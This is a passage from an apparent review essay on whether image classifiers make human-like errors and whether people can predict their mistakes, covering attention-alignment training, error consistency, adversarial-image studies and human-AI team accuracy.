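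In one example, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context groups the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. When the context image shows a deer, people group the two pictures with animals and pick the canoe.

The method computes a matrix A from the context image c and uses it to reweight the features of images i and j:

similarity = xᵢᵀ A(c) xⱼ

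Suppose there are only two features, one for animals and one for vehicles. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the horse-drawn cart (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer, as context, doubles the animal feature's weight and halves the vehicle feature's, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out.

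The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined those two with each of the six rejected images to make six triplets, with the central image as context. The context-sensitive model predicted the odd one out up to 15% more accurately than a version without context. It improved predictions for all six networks in the study, including three already trained with AligNet.

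Some gain was to be expected, because people chose by similarity to the central image and the version without context had no information about that image. The experiment also tested predictions of similarity choices, not of classification errors. An ordinary classifier usually receives one image at a time, so it is unclear what would serve as the context.

### Training on where people look or click

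A network can also learn which parts of an image people consider important. In an online game called ClickMe, a person marks the parts of a photograph that best identify the object, and a neural network tries to recognise it from those parts alone. Averaging the marks over players gives an importance map for each photograph. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) added these maps to the training of a ResNet-50 with an attention mechanism. The network's maps then explained 87.6% of the variation in the human maps, up from 63.0%, and its classification accuracy also improved.

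Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared ClickMe maps with maps from 84 networks. They computed each network's maps from the gradient of its output with respect to each pixel, which shows how much a tiny change in that pixel would alter the output. They correlated these maps with the ClickMe maps and divided the result by the agreement between groups of people, so 100% would mean that a network matched people as well as people matched each other.

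DenseNet-121 had the highest agreement with people, at 38%. Among more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, had only 22% agreement, the same as a network with 63% accuracy that uses only small image patches. Half of the networks did no better than a single average of all the human maps. That average mainly reflects the fact that objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph.

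To counter this trend, Fel and colleagues added a term to the training objective, which they call the neural harmonizer:

L = cross-entropy + λ Σₖ ‖network mapₖ − human mapₖ‖

The loss puts both maps on the same scale and compares only the parts of each with above-average importance. It sums this comparison over several versions of the maps, from fine to coarse. The full objective also includes ordinary weight decay. A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%, so the trade-off between accuracy and agreement is not inevitable. Some of the accuracy gain may have come from the new training recipe, since Fel and colleagues confirmed only for ResNet-50 and VGG16 that the recipe alone gave the usual accuracy.

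In another experiment, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture contained an animal when between 1% and 100% of its important pixels were visible. The harmonized transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels in much the same way as people's did, although it had not been trained on this task. But a network that has learned to rely on the parts people mark should do well when only those parts are visible. The accuracies are also averages over pictures, so they can't show whether the network and people failed on the same ones.

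Training on human eye movements has given mixed results. *Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Human Eye Movements* (2022) reports an attempt that did not bring the networks' attention maps closer to people's overall. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, had more success with a vision transformer. He trained only its attention weights, which control how it combines information from different image patches, to match maps of where people looked. A control network was trained the same way, but with the maps assigned to the wrong images.

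The trained network matched human maps better than the original or the control did and, like people, came to favour small objects over large ones. Its preference for animate over inanimate regions increased only slightly, with the gap in attention growing from 0.021 to 0.029, compared with 0.077 in people. About half of that increase also occurred in the control. Accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and unusual images hardly changed. When Knights applied an equivalent procedure to a ResNet-50, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7% and its maps became less human-like.

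Knights interprets the transformer's stable accuracy as a sign that human-like attention does not harm performance. It could also mean that the new attention had little influence on the network's answers. Comparing the network's errors before and after training could help decide between these explanations, but the study reports only accuracy.

### Whether the errors change too

Human-like similarity judgments do not guarantee human-like errors, as AligNet's first step illustrates. If the adapter's matrix W is invertible, a final classification layer can undo the adapter, so it can compute the same class scores from the new embeddings as from the original ones. Two classifiers could therefore differ widely in their agreement with people on the odd-one-out task and still give the same answer for every image. By contrast, training AligNet's students changes the whole network, so their errors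 may well change, though not necessarily to become more like people's.

A network's errors can also become more human-like without any change to what it has learned, as OpenCLIP's did when Wolff and colleagues blurred its test images. Whether a network recognises a particular blurred image of a dog may depend more on the details it can use than on whether its embeddings place dogs near cats.

*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared such measures across 42 existing models. Agreement on the odd-one-out task was more closely related to how well a model predicted activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than to the other behavioural scores, which included error consistency with people. The similarity of attention maps did not correlate significantly with any other measure. However, the significance test was so strict that, with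 42 models, a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to pass. The results are therefore better evidence against a strong relation between human-like attention and human-like errors than against a moderate one.

*More Accurate, Less Human* also measured both similarity judgments and error consistency. Of the 15 image networks, CLIP best matched people's odd-one-out choices, and its error consistency with people on silhouettes nearly reached the human ceiling. But human-like errors did not always come with human-like similarity judgments. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the most human-like errors of the seven open vision-language models, yet none of the seven did better on the odd-one-out task than a model that always chose the same position. These models answered in words, so they may have represented the similarities but failed to use them in their answers.

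Xu and colleagues found that networks with more similar internal activity also tend to share more errors, which suggests the opposite. But they found this correlation by comparing pairs of networks, which often share training data and architecture. Either could make both their errors and their internal activity similar.

All three comparisons use existing models, which differ in many ways besides their similarity judgments or attention. A more direct test would measure a network's error consistency with people before and after training it on human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their AligNet models, and the images and human answers in model-vs-human are public, so this test would not require a new human experiment.

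## Whether people can predict a classifier's mistakes

In a test of whether people can foresee a classifier's mistakes, a person sees an image and commits to a prediction before seeing the classifier's answer. In some tests the person predicts only whether the classifier will be right, and in others they predict which label it will give. Error consistency and ratings of reasonableness don't measure whether people can make these predictions.

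The raters in Olmo and colleagues' study had hindsight, which makes both questions look easier than they are. Recognising why a network gave a label is also easier than predicting the label. Most people can see why a network might call a round golden blob a "bagel", but few would probably guess "bagel" without a hint.

Scoring also has to separate predicting the classifier's answer from knowing the right one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a paper on how well people or programs can predict a model's output, describes tests that give participants an explanation along with the input. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) runs one such test with pictures of birds, and scores whether participants pick the model's class separately from whether they pick the true class. Without separate scores, anyone who knows birds would seem good at predicting an accurate model. A person who always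 expects a 90% accurate classifier to be right will be correct 90% of the time without predicting any of its mistakes.

### Guessing the labels of adversarial images

The best-known experiments used images designed to fool networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers to pictures, and asked them to guess its answer. Some images were abstract patterns that a program had evolved until AlexNet classified them as objects with high confidence. Others looked like television static. The rest were handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-made objects with a misleading surface. Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people for every experiment except the last, for which they recruited 400.

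Participants usually chose from a list of labels. For the static, they received a label and chose the matching image from eight. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated the average share of images on which a participant agreed with the machine:

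| Images and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
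| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading surface, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions of the two tests with 48 labels. Random guessing produces one match in 48 images on average, so participants with two or more matches were counted as agreeing with the machine, as were half of those with exactly one. By this standard, 45% of participants would agree with the machine if they all guessed at random. None of the 335 participants in these tests matched the machine on half or more of the images.

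Agreement also varied between images. A few, such as a pattern labelled "chainlink fence", looked like the named object. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues argue that for many of the others, participants used colour or curvature to rule out unlikely labels, then guessed.

In a test of this, participants chose one of four labels for each of ten of the patterns. When the other three labels were random, participants chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and participants had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". In another experiment, with newly made static-like images, participants did no better than chance on any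 image.

The researchers picked the tempting labels by hand, so the 28.5% depends partly on their choices. But an ImageNet classifier chooses from 1,000 labels, and anyone predicting its answer would have to reject all the tempting ones. Together, the two studies suggest that people can often reject an implausible label but can seldom identify which plausible label the classifier chose.

In the tests with 48 labels, people asked to guess the machine's answer matched it on 10.1% of the images, and people asked simply to label the images matched it on 10.0%. This suggests that participants based their predictions on their own impression of the picture, and that trying to think like a machine didn't help.

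Neither study shows whether people can foresee a failure, because the participants knew that every image had produced a surprising answer. Zhou and Firestone found signs that participants improved with practice on the static, but all eight images stayed on the screen while the labels changed, so the improvement may have come partly from elimination.

### Practice with ordinary photographs

*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether practice helps people predict a classifier's answers, using photographs that nobody had altered to fool a network. The classifier decided whether a picture was about baseball, and most of the non-baseball pictures showed other sports. The 149 participants saw 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For each photograph, they predicted the classifier's answer and then learned what it was.

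One group saw only the photographs. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw the four images that the classifier's internal features placed closest to each one. These neighbours might show that the classifier grouped a soccer field with baseball fields, for instance. The table gives the average number of correct predictions per block:

| Participants | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
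|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| With similar images from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting a correct answer | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The similar images helped, and the difference between the groups in the last block was highly significant. But the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so a participant who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. Only the group with similar images exceeded this score, by 0.3 in the last block. Glasgow and colleagues report no test of whether that margin could be due to chance.

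A score below 14 means that most of the failures participants predicted did not happen. Feedback on 60 images did not correct this, at least without the neighbours. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers found no learning over several trials.

The neighbours may have helped participants guess the classifier's answer for each photograph more than they taught them how the classifier behaves. Participants predicted better when more of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier would choose. The neighbours also made participants less accurate when they classified the photographs themselves, with accuracy falling from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two.

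Some participants revised their ideas about the classifier. One who did well first expected it to rely on bats and gloves, then decided that the field and the uniforms mattered more. Others found no pattern. The classifier was over 90% accurate on the full collection, but the researchers chose photographs on which it was less accurate. In ordinary use it would fail less often, so people would have fewer mistakes to learn from, and always predicting success would be harder to beat.

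### Which errors people can learn

Whether people learn a system's errors depends on how regular the errors are. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this with a game about an assembly line. A simulated classifier said whether each object was defective. The player could accept its answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that supplied the correct answer for no gain or loss. The defects followed no learnable rule, so players could earn money only by learning when the classifier failed.

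Bansal and colleagues call the division between a system's successes and failures its error boundary. In one version of the game, the classifier failed on every small circle and nowhere else. One player first learned to distrust the classifier on small red circles but still lost money on small blue ones. After learning about the blue ones, the player made another mistake on a red one and only then worked out that colour didn't matter. After about 45 rounds, this player rarely made a wrong decision.

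Players earned more when one combination of two features, such as red and square, described all the failures than when two combinations did. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Irregular failures were also harder to learn. When the classifier failed on 85% of the objects that matched the rule and never on others, players still improved over time. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share of players making the best choice stayed near 50%.

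The payoffs may explain part of this last result. Outside the rule, accepting an answer that is right 85% of the time earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when the answer is always right. A cautious player might reject such answers even after learning the rule, because the average gain is so small. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude careless ones, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

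The errors in the game had little to do with what people find difficult, yet players learned the ones that followed a pattern. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a similar result from a strategy game. Researchers made a program fail under arbitrary conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the condition could lure the enemy elsewhere and keep using the program.

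A real image classifier doesn't come with such a simple rule, but software can look for one. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces a program that searches for groups of similar images on which people rely on a model too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in words, and people study the descriptions and examples before they start work. This training raised the joint accuracy of people and an object detector by 5.2% when the task was to find traffic lights in noisy road pictures. It had no effect when the task was to answer multiple-choice text questions.

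The traffic-light experiment measured joint accuracy but didn't test whether people could predict the classifier's errors, so the training may have helped them without enabling them to foresee individual mistakes. An earlier experiment, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), checked this more directly. After studying selected examples, about half of the participants could correctly identify where the AI failed, and those participants performed better.

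What people learn about a classifier's mistakes can become outdated when the classifier is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that an update should remain compatible with what users have learned about a system. Even a more accurate version can make a team perform worse if it fails on inputs where people have come to trust the system.

### Software that predicts failures

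Much of the newest work on predicting the failures of vision models uses software rather than people to make the predictions. The usual method treats an answer as doubtful when its softmax probability is low. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that this method misses confident errors, and looks for warning signs in the network's internal features. It finds that most existing measures of these features repeat information already in the softmax probability. *FailSAE* (2026) trains a separate predictor to classify vision-language models' answers as correct or as failures on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial images.

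These methods could warn a user, but they use information from inside the model that a person looking at the picture doesn't have, so their success wouldn't make a mistake predictable in the sense used here. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes replacing human participants with language models as a response to the cost of human studies. Success in such experiments wouldn't show that people can predict a mistake either, because a language model may predict another model's output in ways that people can't.

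### Would human-like errors be easier to predict?

A common argument for human-like classifiers is that people expect a machine to struggle where they would, so they could predict a human-like classifier's mistakes without training. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) makes a version of this argument for image classifiers and suggests three remedies for mistaken expectations: building algorithms that match human cognition, giving users explanations, and training users.

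There is good evidence that people expect machines to do worse on problems that people find hard, though most of it concerns language models. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked people to predict performance on school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the 414 problems, and its success was unrelated to how many people solved each one. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems people find hard. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as they did for a human solver, which suggests that people only partly project their own difficulties onto a machine.

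Projection can also distort people's overall impression of a system. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some came from more reasonable misunderstandings of the question. Later, 39% of the parents who saw the less reasonable answers chose a link to the chatbot over links to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. An error that seems unreasonable can therefore make people expect more failures overall, even if it doesn't help them predict where the next one will occur.

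The argument also requires human-like errors to be similar enough for projection to work, and error consistency offers a way to check this. Suppose a person and a classifier are each right on 80 of 100 images, and the person predicts that the classifier will fail on exactly the images the person would get wrong. The share of correct predictions is then the observed agreement in the formula for κ:

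correct predictions = expected + κ × (1 − expected)

Expected agreement is 0.68 here, which gives these results:

| κ | Correct predictions | Failures foreseen, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 4 |
| 0.20 | 74% | 7 |
| 0.43 | 82% | 11 |
| 1 | 100% | 20 |

On the model-vs-human benchmark, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a κ of about 0.2 with people, and people have a κ of 0.43 with each other. At these levels, projection is right less often than always predicting success, which would be right 80% of the time, for a network like ResNet-50, and only slightly more often for a classifier as human-like as another person. But someone using projection would foresee about half of the more human-like classifier's failures, while someone who always predicted success would foresee none. That difference could matter a great deal if failures are serious.

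This calculation is a simplification. People don't know exactly which images they would get wrong, but they can tell that some are harder than others, which could improve their predictions. But someone with more time to look than the benchmark allows would make few mistakes, so they would predict few failures by projection. The participants in the baseball experiment recognised about 98% of the photographs when they saw them without neighbours, while the classifier got only 70% right.

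The main objection to the argument is that people can learn to predict errors unlike their own. In Mueller's example, VGG-16 will label an unfamiliar kind of dog as some particular breed because ImageNet has no general class for "dog". A person wouldn't make this mistake, but anyone who knows the list of classes can predict it, though perhaps not which breed the network will choose.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested such learning over 60 rounds. Participants assigned mathematics problems to people or to an AI that did better on the hard ones and worse on the easy ones, and saw whether each choice succeeded. When the AI had a name and a chatty style, 55% ended up using it only for the hard problems, which was the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 73% did. Many people can therefore learn a pattern that contradicts their own sense of difficulty, but presenting the AI as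 human-like makes the pattern harder to learn if its errors aren't human-like.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, use calculators to make the general point that a tool can be very unlike people but easy to predict. In their experiment, 577 people watched a tool draw diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it. Those who had seen it fail on easy diagrams bid an average of $0.23, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid $0.25, which was not a significant difference. People apparently didn't much mind the less human pattern of failing on easy diagrams, perhaps because both patterns were easy to notice. However, the bids measured people's willingness to rely on the tool, not how accurately they could predict what it would do.

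No published study appears to have trained an image classifier with soft labels, a class hierarchy, knowledge of context or human similarity judgments and tested whether people could predict its mistakes. Mueller proposed human-like algorithms but did not test them. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that even simpler comparisons, between different patterns of AI errors, were rare in earlier research. The claim that such training makes errors more predictable is therefore an inference from studies of projection, and the baseball experiment gives little reason to expect a large effect.

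### When different errors are useful

Errors unlike people's can also be useful, because a person and a classifier can correct each other only if they fail on different images. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, measured this advantage on CIFAR-10 photographs, each labeled by three people. The people were about 82% accurate. Thirteen networks, trained on such imperfect labels with different methods, were between 84.5% and 90.0% accurate.

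The networks tended to give the same wrong answers as each other, while people gave different ones. On photographs where the networks were less confident, their accuracy fell sharply but people's hardly changed. However, photographs that people labelled slowly or disagreed about were harder for both people and networks. People should therefore be able to predict some of a network's mistakes from how hard a photograph seems, but miss many on photographs they find easy.

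Liu, Wei and colleagues then combined each network with a partner. An ideal team is right whenever either member is right. Their practical team used the partner's answer whenever the network's confidence was below a threshold. These are the results for a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy:

| Team | Ideal choice | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 84.96% | 84.96% |
| With the best second network | 92.34% | 87.33% |
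| With one person | 95.82% | 90.05% |
| With the majority vote of three people | 97.13% | 93.15% |

The person was right on 81.88% of the photographs, but pairing a network with the person worked better than pairing it with a second network that had 89.95% accuracy. The practical team with one person also outperformed both of its members. For all thirteen networks, adding a person helped more than adding another network.

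In the ideal figures, the network and the person were both wrong on 4.18% of the photographs, which gives a κ of about 0.10. The network and its best partner among the other networks were both wrong on 7.66%, for a κ of about 0.56. The network therefore did not come to make its mistakes on the same photographs as people, even though it had learned from labels that included many human mistakes.

The people also shared few errors with each other, though, so the low κ doesn't prove that people and networks process the photographs differently. The majority vote of the three people was right on 91% of the photographs, close to the 92% or so expected if their errors were completely unrelated. Many of the human errors were probably careless slips, but a network can correct slips as well as misperceptions, so the team benefits either way.

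More similar errors would reduce that gain. If a person and a classifier are each 80% accurate, an ideal team of the two could reach 96% accuracy when κ is 0, 89% when κ is 0.43, and 80% when κ is 1. When κ is 1, the person could predict every failure by projection but couldn't correct any without a closer look or other help. Anthis and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a human-like tool may be easier to predict but adds less to what its user can already do.

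The conflict is strongest when people predict by projection. In the assembly-line game, players benefited from failures that were both regular and unlike their own, because they could learn when to override the classifier and had a reliable way to get the right answer. Ordinary networks seem harder to work with, because Caglar and colleagues found that their most common wrong answers can change with the distortion. The teams in the CIFAR-10 study did not have to predict mistakes, because the network's confidence determined whose answer to use. That rule fails when the network is confidently wrong, which is when a person's ability to foresee the mistake would be most useful.
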